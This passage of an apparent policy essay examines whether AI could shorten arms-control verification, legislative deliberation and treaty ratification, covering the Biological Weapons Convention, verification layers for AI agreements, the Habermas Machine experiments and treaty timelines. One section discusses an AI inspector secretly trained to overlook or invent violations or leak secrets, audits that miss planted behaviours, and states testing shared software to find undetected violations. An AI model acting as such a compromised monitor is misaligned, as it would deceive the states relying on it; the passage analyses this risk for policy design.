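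Iran is an extreme case because of the war, but legal limits on access have a similar effect in peacetime. Thirteen states with little or no declared nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that suspends the IAEA's right to carry out verification. The agency no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for any of them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on how to check compliance. They negotiated a verification protocol during the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States refused to support the result. Verification is also technically harder than for nuclear material, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Fluegel (2025) notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists have come to think true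 verification may be impossible.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Specialists disagreed about how useful AI would be, but Fluegel found none who thought it could fill the verification gap alone. He still urged members to take the opportunity, because the United States had resisted binding verification for decades.

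Little detail followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a long-standing participant in the convention's meetings, reports that the United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December 2025 session. At a lunchtime event that month, a senior State Department official suggested that AI could help states fill in their reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He added that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech.

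A Working Group that members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty has continued to negotiate. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is a daily account of its session of 17–21 August 2026, which formally adopted only a short procedural report. By then, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft final report, including almost all of the passages on what talks about verification might cover. Those passages would set up another working group to discuss a verification system, not create one, and the United States questioned wording about whether that group's results could be legally binding.

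The group decides by consensus, so one state can block the agreement, and every part is provisional until delegates accept the whole text. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The chair warned that measures the conference only begins to set up might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. Delegates checked earlier documents in other languages to work out whether "biannual" meant twice a year or every two years. AI could have helped with that, but the larger obstacle in August was that several delegations refused in the formal session to confirm wording they had accepted informally.

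### What AI can do without a verification regime

Some uses of AI need no new agreement. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes software that would look for gaps and sudden changes by reading members' voluntary annual reports together with public information such as budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. If a busy laboratory stopped publishing, for example, a human analyst could examine the case, and another state could ask for an explanation under the convention's existing consultation procedure.

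Such software would give an uneven picture because only 39 of the 113 states that submitted reports made them public. Software that relied on those reports would examine the most open states closely but reveal little about the others. A laboratory might also stop publishing for innocent reasons, such as losing its funding or applying for a patent. Nuclear inspectors can visit a site to follow up a suspicion, but this convention gives nobody the right to make routine visits, so a suspicion could remain unresolved for years.

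The article suggests a one-year voluntary pilot, with success measured by the completeness of reports, the number of clarifying exchanges and feedback from users. These are sensible measures for a transparency project, but they would not show whether the software can detect a weapons programme. Testing that would require known cases.

AI can also help companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Most screening today compares orders with lists of known dangerous organisms, whereas AI might recognise a harmful sequence that isn't on any list. Companies can adopt AI screening without a treaty. It would be more effective against individuals and small groups than against a government that can make its own DNA.

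### Verification schemes for AI agreements

An international agreement on AI would also start without an inspection agency. States might agree, for instance, to test powerful models before releasing them widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance when AI work uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish that each state's declared models were trained and tested as claimed, and that the state had no undeclared projects in known or hidden data centres.

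Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The last two columns of the table separate data review, where AI could help, from everything else each layer requires.

| Layer | How it would work | Where AI could help | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Analysing the records | Chips that both sides trust |
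| Network taps | Devices copy the data that pass between chips | Comparing the data with the declared work | Jointly vetted devices inside data centres |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and secure computers repeat parts of the declared work | Finding discrepancies | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Sorting and comparing reports | Staff who know of a violation and dare to report it |
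| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Finding contradictions between accounts | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information secretly | Translating and searching | Sources, and other states' belief in secret evidence |

In sensor-based verification, a developer declares a training run and gives inspectors saved copies of the model from several points along the way. Inspectors pick one stretch at random and repeat it on a computer that both sides have secured. If the result matches the next saved copy, the declaration is probably true for that stretch. Inspectors then use power meters to check whether the declared runs account for all the computing. If the readings indicate that 10,000 chips were busy for three months and the declared work accounts for only 8,000, the developer has to explain the other 2,000.

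Software can do nearly all of that checking, so reviewing the data should take less work than in nuclear safeguards. But someone must first install the meters and secure the computers, and much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on open problems, such as detecting code or data designed to fool the repeated run and confirming that a chip's physical layout matches its published design. AI may speed up some of this research, since much of it is programming and analysis. The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start sooner, although how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

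AI progress also makes the inspectors' task larger. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an agreement that bans training above a set amount of computing and requires all large groups of chips to be monitored. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. In two years, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 1,100 chips at the slowest rate and three at the fastest. Inspectors would have to find and monitor ever smaller sites, and if AI sped up research, those sites would shrink sooner.

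Most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes monitoring easier. Barnett sees military sites as a serious difficulty, because a state may refuse to admit rivals even if it has nothing to hide. AI could use satellite images and chip sales records to identify a suspicious building, but if inspectors couldn't visit it, they would have the same problem as at Isfahan.

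### Whether rivals could trust the same AI inspector

If the United States and China agreed to let an AI system review the data from each other's data centres, whoever built the system could train it to overlook one side's violations, invent the other's or leak secrets. Testing might not expose this, since even the best automated audits in the AuditBench experiments often missed planted behaviours. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, some governments would probably also resist letting one country or company control an AI system that monitored biological weapons.

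Rival countries need to trust an AI monitoring system most when it reports that nothing happened, because that answer is hard to check. If the software flags a moment in camera footage when a cask left a spent-fuel pond, an inspector from any country can watch the clip, and it doesn't matter who wrote the software. Confirming that no cask left would mean going through all the footage again.

The two sides could reduce that need by each running their own system on the same data and having people examine everything either system flags. If each system misses 5% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25%. In the earlier example, they would flag about 39,600 of the million events, which people could check in 660 hours. Review would still be 25 times as fast as without AI, and neither side would depend on the other's software. As with related AI graders, the benefit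 shrinks if both systems tend to miss the same things.

This works for footage that both sides are allowed to see. Data from inside an AI data centre can reveal a model's weights and code, which no government or company wants to show a rival. Baker and colleagues propose analysing such data on small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure, so that only the result leaves the clusters. But if the data stays secret, people can't use it to check the result, so both sides have to trust the software and the machines.

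The states could inspect the software together beforehand and confirm that the cluster runs the same version. But a state with its own copy could test violations against it until it found one the software missed. A simple program would be easier to agree on than a general-purpose language model, because both sides can work out in advance what a repeated training run should produce. They can't fully explain why a language model flags a declaration as suspicious.

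If rivals cannot agree on any monitoring system, Barnett suggests as a last resort that they switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors check that they have done so. These inspections need almost no data analysis, but each side would have to let the inspectors in and give up the income from its chips.

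## Deliberation time and legitimacy

Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that accept it, a legislature's decision can bind people who opposed it. Those people need another reason to accept the result, and that reason usually depends partly on how the legislature decided. The symmetry argument's fourth premise is that the steps AI cannot shorten do not take up most of the total time. Within one country, whether this is true depends on how much of the time spent deciding is needed.

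In the early 2000s, Americans began to worry that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* how patients, experts and advocates went through many rounds of public consultation and produced a new formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years. Few people would defend taking the full 20 years, but the same formula might not have won as much support if officials had announced it after a week.

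### Time that is only a cost

If analysts need three months to summarise public comments and software can do it equally well in two hours, the legislature loses nothing by using the software. Other periods are part of making the decision, because people use them to find out about a proposal, object to it, hear their opponents and sometimes change their minds. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if a step took only a day.

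| Step | What would happen if it took a day | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a summary, translation or legal check | Nothing worse, if the result is equally good | Nothing; it is only a cost |
| Inviting objections | Most of the people affected would miss the chance | Giving people a say |
| Hearing opponents before a vote | Members would vote on their first impressions | Changing minds |
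| Bargaining over amendments | AI could draft each compromise, but the parties might not be ready to accept it | Partly drafting, partly persuasion |
| Challenging a rule after adoption | Few people would have felt its effects yet | Correcting mistakes |

A comment period can give people time both to deliberate and to read and write. During a 60-day period, a trade association may wait five weeks for its committee to meet and then write its reply in an afternoon. AI can help write the reply, and it can explain a draft law to people who would never have read it. An agency might then be able to shorten the comment period, but not by the same factor as AI shortens the reading and writing.

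### Democracy and social acceleration

The political theorist William Scheuerman writes in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) that liberal thought since Montesquieu has given legislatures special standing because they deliberate at length among people with different views. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 70, a 1788 defence of the US Constitution, that "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit" in a legislature. He wanted the president, by contrast, to act with "dispatch". If society speeds up and demands quicker responses, this division of labour favours the executive. Scheuerman suspects that this shift has helped presidents gain power, but says that only systematic research could show whether it has.

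The sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls the problem "desynchronisation", meaning that the economy and technology change too fast for democratic institutions to steer them. His theory also challenges the symmetry argument. In *Acceleration theory, temporal regimes, and politics today* (Torres and Rosa, 2021), he calls it an illusion that faster equipment can cure a shortage of time, because modern societies have to keep growing and accelerating just to maintain their institutions. On this view, AI that helped officials work faster would soon leave them with more to do. But Rosa does not defend delay for its own sake, and remarks that a fast ambulance is better than a slow one.

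These theories are easier to illustrate than to test. Van Kersbergen's research proposal, *SLOMODEMO*, says that the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision. In *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, Saward (2015) objects that how fast something moves does not determine how well a state can control it. Governments can regulate some fast-moving investment, yet they struggle with global warming and ageing populations, which develop over decades. He also points out that politicians can manage the appearance of speed. For example, a mayor may promise immediate action in public while consulting widely in private.

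Scheuerman himself doubts that popular deliberation must always be slow. Early American legislators travelled for days to meet, and news could take weeks to arrive, so poor transport and communication caused some of the delay that their successors came to regard as wise. He leaves open whether people who can communicate instantly will also think carefully.

### A statute written overnight

Suppose an AI system writes overnight the same text that a legislature would have passed after two years of hearings, amendments and votes. Whether the AI's version lacks anything depends on what makes a law legitimate.

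On an outcome-based view, people have reason to accept a law if it has good effects. If an AI system wrote overnight the same statute that a legislature would have reached after two years of debate, the overnight version would be as good as the slow one and could take effect two years sooner. But nobody could know that the text was the same without holding the debate. People would have to trust the system's record of predicting other statutes, and that record would stop growing once legislatures stopped debating.

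The slow statute would also reflect what happened during the two years. ChatGPT, for example, came out while legislators were still working on the AI Act. To produce the final text on the day the Commission proposed the law, an AI system would have had to predict both ChatGPT and the legislators' response to it. Debating a clause also teaches legislators why it is there, which helps them when they need to fix it.

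Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, ran a modest real version of the experiment. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the transcripts of the final debates on three Canadian bills, on net-zero emissions, forced labour in supply chains and online news, and asked it to recommend three conservative and three liberal policies for each bill. Some recommendations matched the bill, some complemented it and others departed from it. The model also identified arguments that the bills did not address. But it worked from debates that had already taken place, and Koshy and Mordue checked its recommendations against what members of parliament had said, which would be impossible without a real debate.

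On a procedure-based view, people have reason to accept a law because of how it was made: they could object, their representatives voted, and those who lost can campaign to change it. A bill that AI writes overnight, however good, is therefore only a draft until it has gone through that process.

The legislature could vote on the draft the next morning. This would give it legal force, but people outside the legislature would have had no chance to object. If the legislature instead published the draft and voted three months later, it would restore much of that chance and still finish 21 months early. Some objectors might find that the AI had already answered their points, but they could still reasonably want to make those points themselves and hear a representative reply, because voters can remove a representative at the next election.

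In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that relying on algorithms in public decisions threatens legitimacy, even if the algorithms decide better than people do, because it reduces people's opportunities to take part in those decisions and to understand them. He doubts that societies could fully solve this problem by resisting such systems or adapting to them.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr make the strongest legal case for automated administration in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argue that US agencies can use machine learning even for some rulemaking and individual decisions without violating established principles on delegation, due process, equal treatment and transparency. People still choose the algorithm's goal, and an agency can explain that goal and show that the algorithm serves it without tracing every calculation. A defender could add that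 citizens do not follow every step of an official's reasoning either.

Coglianese and Lehr defend agencies that carry out goals a legislature has set, whereas the overnight statute would also set the goals. Their argument therefore applies well to an AI system that works out which models a compute threshold would cover, but gives much less support to one that decides how much risk the public should bear.

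### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has tested whether AI can take over part of deliberation itself. Its Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for statements that people with different opinions can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. A typical discussion had these steps:

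1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading statements.
4. The group ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
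5. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and the group ranked those.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, and this experiment left out the round of criticism, so the result does not show that AI is better than a professional mediator. The system's statements were also longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

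Another experiment is more relevant to deliberation time. All 245 participants wrote criticisms, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that was not given them. The groups preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account, even though the system had already been trained to predict what people would endorse. So the time spent on objections had some value even on an outcome-based view.

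Deliberation with the system also brought people's views closer together. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the shares on each side of a question growing by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. In 60% of discussions, participants said their views had not changed.

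Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out expert testimony and fact-finding, which are among the slower parts of a normal citizens' assembly.

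The system writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. A full discussion of one question with the system lasts about 15 minutes, most of which people spend reading, writing and ranking. If, for illustration, a human mediator took four minutes over each of two statements, the discussion would last 23 minutes. AI would make the whole discussion only about 1.5 times as fast, even though it wrote the statements perhaps a hundred times as fast. *Habermolt* (2026) likewise notes that AI mediators in general save the mediator's time but not the participants'. It explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That could remove the limit set by participants' time, but people would then be in much the same position as those who received the overnight statute.

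AI could help more with very large groups, which no human mediator could manage, but the result would be hard to check. If 1,000 people each write 65 words, the average in the experiments, reading everything at 250 words a minute takes more than four hours. Tessler and colleagues suggest an approach that still needs testing. It would divide the participants into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables into ten clusters of ten. A participant could read the opinions at her own table, the statements of the ten tables in her cluster, and the statements of all ten clusters. At the length of the system's statements in the experiments, that is about 3,200 words, or 13 minutes. Together, the participants could check every stage, though none of them would check everything.

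Critics have mostly questioned what the system is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation need not aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that designers make political choices when they select training data and decide how to combine people's preferences. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants never interact directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

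Tessler and colleagues answer part of the first criticism. A group statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. The system also gave minorities some protection. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the 2026 article acknowledges that private mediation may not build the trust and empathy that develop face to face. A minority may need that trust long after everyone has agreed on the wording of a law, because it has to live with the result.

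### Whether people accept decisions made by AI

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements but still endorsed them. The statements were not binding, however, so the experiments do not show whether people would accept an AI system's decision about their taxes or jobs.

In an online experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), 572 people judged decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by politicians and AI together. Participants thought the existing system, in which politicians decide without AI, gave citizens the most say. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to see decision-making by AI alone as illegitimate.

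People may therefore accept a lot of AI assistance as long as politicians remain in charge. That would favour the symmetry argument, because assistance accounts for most of the time AI saves. However, Starke and Lünich measured reactions to a description of such an arrangement. People who actually lose a benefit or a permit may judge the process more harshly, especially if the politician in charge cannot explain the decision. The public could also trust a badly designed system or reject a fair one, so acceptance doesn't show that people have good reason to accept a system.

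### The dangers of hurrying

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Robert Kennedy's view that a decision on the Cuban missile crisis within 24 hours would have been riskier. His view concerns the time people need to change their minds. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. During those six days, several advisers who had at first favoured air strikes came to support the blockade. AI might have listed the options within an hour, but the advisers would still have needed time to argue about them. Their deliberation probably improved the decision, but they met in secret, so the public had no say in it.

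Speed also makes it tempting for officials to approve AI output without checking it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do the checking the policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. By this reasoning, adding an official's signature to the overnight statute could make matters worse, because it would imply that someone had checked the statute when nobody had.

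Officials do not always defer to software, though. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted it. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. The experiments also used short cases, and an official who receives a 300-page draft the night before a deadline has much less chance of finding a mistake.

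Whoever controls an AI adviser or mediator could also use it to steer a debate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of steering and found no evidence that slanted statements explained the changes in opinion, but they had designed their system to find common ground. A longer debate gives opponents time to notice manipulation and reply, which they may not have if the vote takes place the next morning.

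### Ways to decide faster

Better information can shorten deliberation without removing it. Legislators who receive clear answers on the first day may need fewer hearings, and AI can show them early which clauses they actually disagree about. In the earlier example of a 24-month cycle, tenfold faster analysis still left 14 months of consultation and approval. If better information also halved those 14 months, the cycle would take eight months, and the overall speed-up would rise from a factor of 1.6 to 3. That would exceed AI's current speed-up of AI development, which is a factor of about two at most.

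No experiment has shown that AI can halve the time a legislature needs, and some of the time it might save matters more than the rest. Professional lobbyists would notice a shorter consultation immediately, while a small charity or a group of patients might learn of it only after it had closed. AI could alert these smaller groups and help them reply, but they would still need time to agree on what to say. A government that shortens its consultations could check whether the same range of people still responds.

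Democracies can also act first and deliberate afterwards. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* calls a sluggish response to a pandemic a crime, but warns that pressure for speed lets a few politicians govern by decree while parliaments and courts lose influence. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Members had to accept or reject them as a package, which made the review much weaker than ordinary lawmaking.

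Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set many of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. Review works best if the law expires unless the legislature passes it again after a full debate, and if the first decision is easy to reverse. Acting before a full debate therefore suits temporary restrictions better than permissions, because a government can lift a mistaken delay on an AI model but cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights.

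Elected representatives could also set broad limits within which standing expert bodies decide quickly, subject to audit and review, as Enow suggests in *The 30-Day problem*. The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold works in a similar way. But experts end up making political choices if the limits are vague, and legislators may stop paying attention.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve the government's AI systems. Congress would list sensitive uses, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, and ban AI from them by default. To use AI for one of these purposes, the president would have to describe the system's design, safeguards, test results and permitted users. Congress could demand changes and would then vote on an exception as an ordinary law, which could include an expiry date.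 Testing and some narrow AI systems would not need this approval. The process is modeled on the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. LawAI argues that if one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

The method is meant to restrain the executive, but it could also save time in regulation. A legislature might spend six months examining a system that revises technical thresholds, then let it make hundreds of revisions within fixed limits without deliberating on each one. People affected by a particular revision would still need a way to challenge it, since the legislature would never have considered their case.

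Approval would also have to keep up with new models. If approval took six months, the government's system could fall three or four records behind at the recent pace of new records on Epoch AI's index. Enow reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon required the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. A separate act of Congress would almost certainly take longer than that. LawAI would let Congress approve some modifications in advance, such as security fixes. If Congress also approved every new model in advance, its members would be voting for a system that nobody had tested.

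LawAI concedes that gridlock in Congress could prevent the government from using AI where it is needed. It recommends a new congressional office with its own technical experts, split between majority and minority staff so that each party has advisers it trusts. Those experts would still depend on tests that can miss hidden behaviour, and members would still need time to ask questions before voting.

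## Ratification and political agreement

A treaty needs the consent of many countries, any of which can refuse to join, while an act of Congress needs the consent of only one country's institutions. The symmetry argument's fourth premise, that the steps AI cannot shorten do not take up most of the total time, is therefore hardest to defend for international agreements.

### From mandate to entry into force

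A treaty usually begins with a mandate, a decision by governments to negotiate on a stated subject. Experts prepare papers and a first draft, delegates bargain over it, and a conference adopts the final text. Governments then sign the treaty, seek the approval their constitutions require, pass any laws they need to carry out their new duties, and deposit documents confirming their consent. The treaty enters into force when enough states have deposited these documents, often after a waiting period set by the text.

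AI could reduce the time needed to write expert papers, compare drafts, translate texts and check domestic law against the treaty. That legal check can be slow in small states, where a few officials handle every treaty. AI could speed up only part of the bargaining, because delegates spend some of that time drafting and some waiting for their governments to make concessions. AI cannot issue the negotiating mandate, cast a parliament's votes or shorten the final wait before the treaty takes effect.

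| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Time from opening to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 2011 | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Never | 30 years so far |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | 5 September 2024 | Not yet | 27 months so far |

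How long a treaty takes to negotiate is a poor guide to how long it will take to enter into force. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in under three years and the chemical weapons treaty in twelve, but only the chemical weapons treaty is in force.

The Paris Agreement took effect quickly partly because each country sets its own emissions target, and some leaders, including President Obama, could join without a vote in the legislature. This also made the agreement easy to leave. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026.

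The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and its text barred it from doing so within two years of opening for signature. Members also had to write laws and set up offices to collect declarations from chemical companies. AI could have made that work easier, but it could have done less to speed up approval by the US Senate, which came five days before the convention took effect and almost three and a half years after President Clinton had asked for it.

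The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Eight have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty therefore remains out of force even though its network of seismic stations and other sensors already operates and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

Four treaties are a small sample, but Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson studied a much larger group, bilateral investment treaties, in *Delayed Ratification* (2013). They found that ratification takes longer when the executive faces stronger domestic constraints, such as a legislature that can block a treaty. Investment treaties tend to follow standard models, so the time needed to read them is unlikely to explain the delay.

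The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding AI treaty on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members (LexBlog). In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, made by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Even if four more signatories ratified in December, the treaty could not enter into force before April 2027.

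### Unable or unwilling

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the AI convention, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to give two reasons for the delay. The first is procedural, since ratification may require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries, a legal review and new domestic rules. The second is political. Governments that sign can already claim credit for supporting the treaty, while entry into force would create a conference of members that could interpret its vague duties and monitor how states carry them out. AI can help with the procedural steps, but it doesn't give governments a reason to want this oversight.

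The convention demands little, which suggests that procedure does not fully explain the delay. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects it to have limited effect because it exempts most private-sector activity. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act, so it needed little new law, but it still took 20 months to ratify.

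How fast institutions act when they want a result helps to show whether their delays elsewhere come from inability or unwillingness. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems. The amending law entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have applied. It moved duties on systems used in areas such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties on AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

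An amendment is much shorter than a whole law, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of political will. The postponement also had a practical cause, since the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. AI might have helped the standards committees draft faster. But once legislators had a deadline they wanted to avoid, they agreed in time, even though EU lawmaking in general had not sped up.

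The American government moved even faster by asking for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the two sides met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The timetable came only nine weeks after the signing because no legislature had to approve anything, which also means nobody can force a company to keep to it.

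The United States and China have agreed on principles almost as quickly. In September, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They disagreed about terms, so they published two versions, with "Super Intelligence" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

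President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and that the details of the incident channel had not been settled. Trump told other leaders the same day that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these accounts mentions inspections or limits on development. Given Trump's stated opposition to global regulation, better analysis would probably not have led the two presidents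 to agree to any.

The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution is not binding, and such an agreement would need the consent of the governments that now oppose it.

Political will can change much faster than procedures. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. Governments reached this agreement without AI, after discussing the subject for years with little result. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it required members to share information rather than give anything up, as the proposed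 US-Chinese incident channel would.

Governments that wait for such a moment may be able to control less by the time it comes. Barnett thinks states' refusal to accept international verification can be reversed, but that algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. An agreement reached a year late, after such a model had been trained, would have to cover far more computers.

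### What AI could add to bargaining

AI might also help governments find terms they are willing to accept. The Habermas Machine did this for small groups of British citizens, who were not bound by government instructions. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, comes closer to bargaining between rivals. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances in private conversation, and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game in an online league. But the game has fixed rules and a known score, and Cicero played to win rather than to find a deal that everyone could accept.

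Negotiators used computer models to predict the consequences of a deal long before current AI systems existed. In the late 1970s, delegates negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model that showed how each proposed fee would affect a mine's profits. James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation, described in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981) how the model helped the delegates compromise on the financial terms.

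The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took twelve years from its adoption in 1982 to enter into force. Most industrial countries stayed out until a further agreement rewrote the seabed rules, and the United States has still not ratified it. Better forecasts can make agreement harder if they show one government that it is likely to win the race for advanced AI.

A third idea is that AI could serve as a confidential intermediary. Suppose two states are negotiating a ceiling on the size of training runs. State A wants a low ceiling but would accept up to 10^27 operations, while State B wants a high one but would accept as little as 10^26. Any ceiling between those limits would be acceptable to both, but neither state wants to reveal its limit. Each could tell its limit to an AI system that announces only whether a deal is possible and, if so, proposes a ceiling halfway between the two limits.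 The states would then delete the system.

An ordinary program could do the same. AI would be useful if the question required judgment, such as whether a state's secret intelligence supports its claim that the other side is cheating. No government is known to have used AI this way in treaty negotiations. The states would also need as much trust in the system as in an AI inspector.

Secrecy also does not stop the parties from lying. State A gets a lower ceiling if it claims a limit of 10^26.3, and State B gets a higher one if it claims 10^26.7. If both do this, the system reports that no deal is possible. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result about this problem in 1983. If a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, either can walk away, and nobody subsidises the trade, then except in special cases no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever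 both would gain. AI could get round this only if it could check the parties' claims, for example by reading internal documents that the parties had not selected or altered.

The evidence supports using AI to draft text and assess its consequences. It has been suggested, but not yet shown, that AI would also help rival governments reach an agreement sooner.

### Agreeing in advance to later changes

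Governments can also agree in the original treaty or law to a quicker way of making later changes, so they go through the slow approval process only once. The times in the last three rows are estimates, because no government has used these designs for advanced AI.

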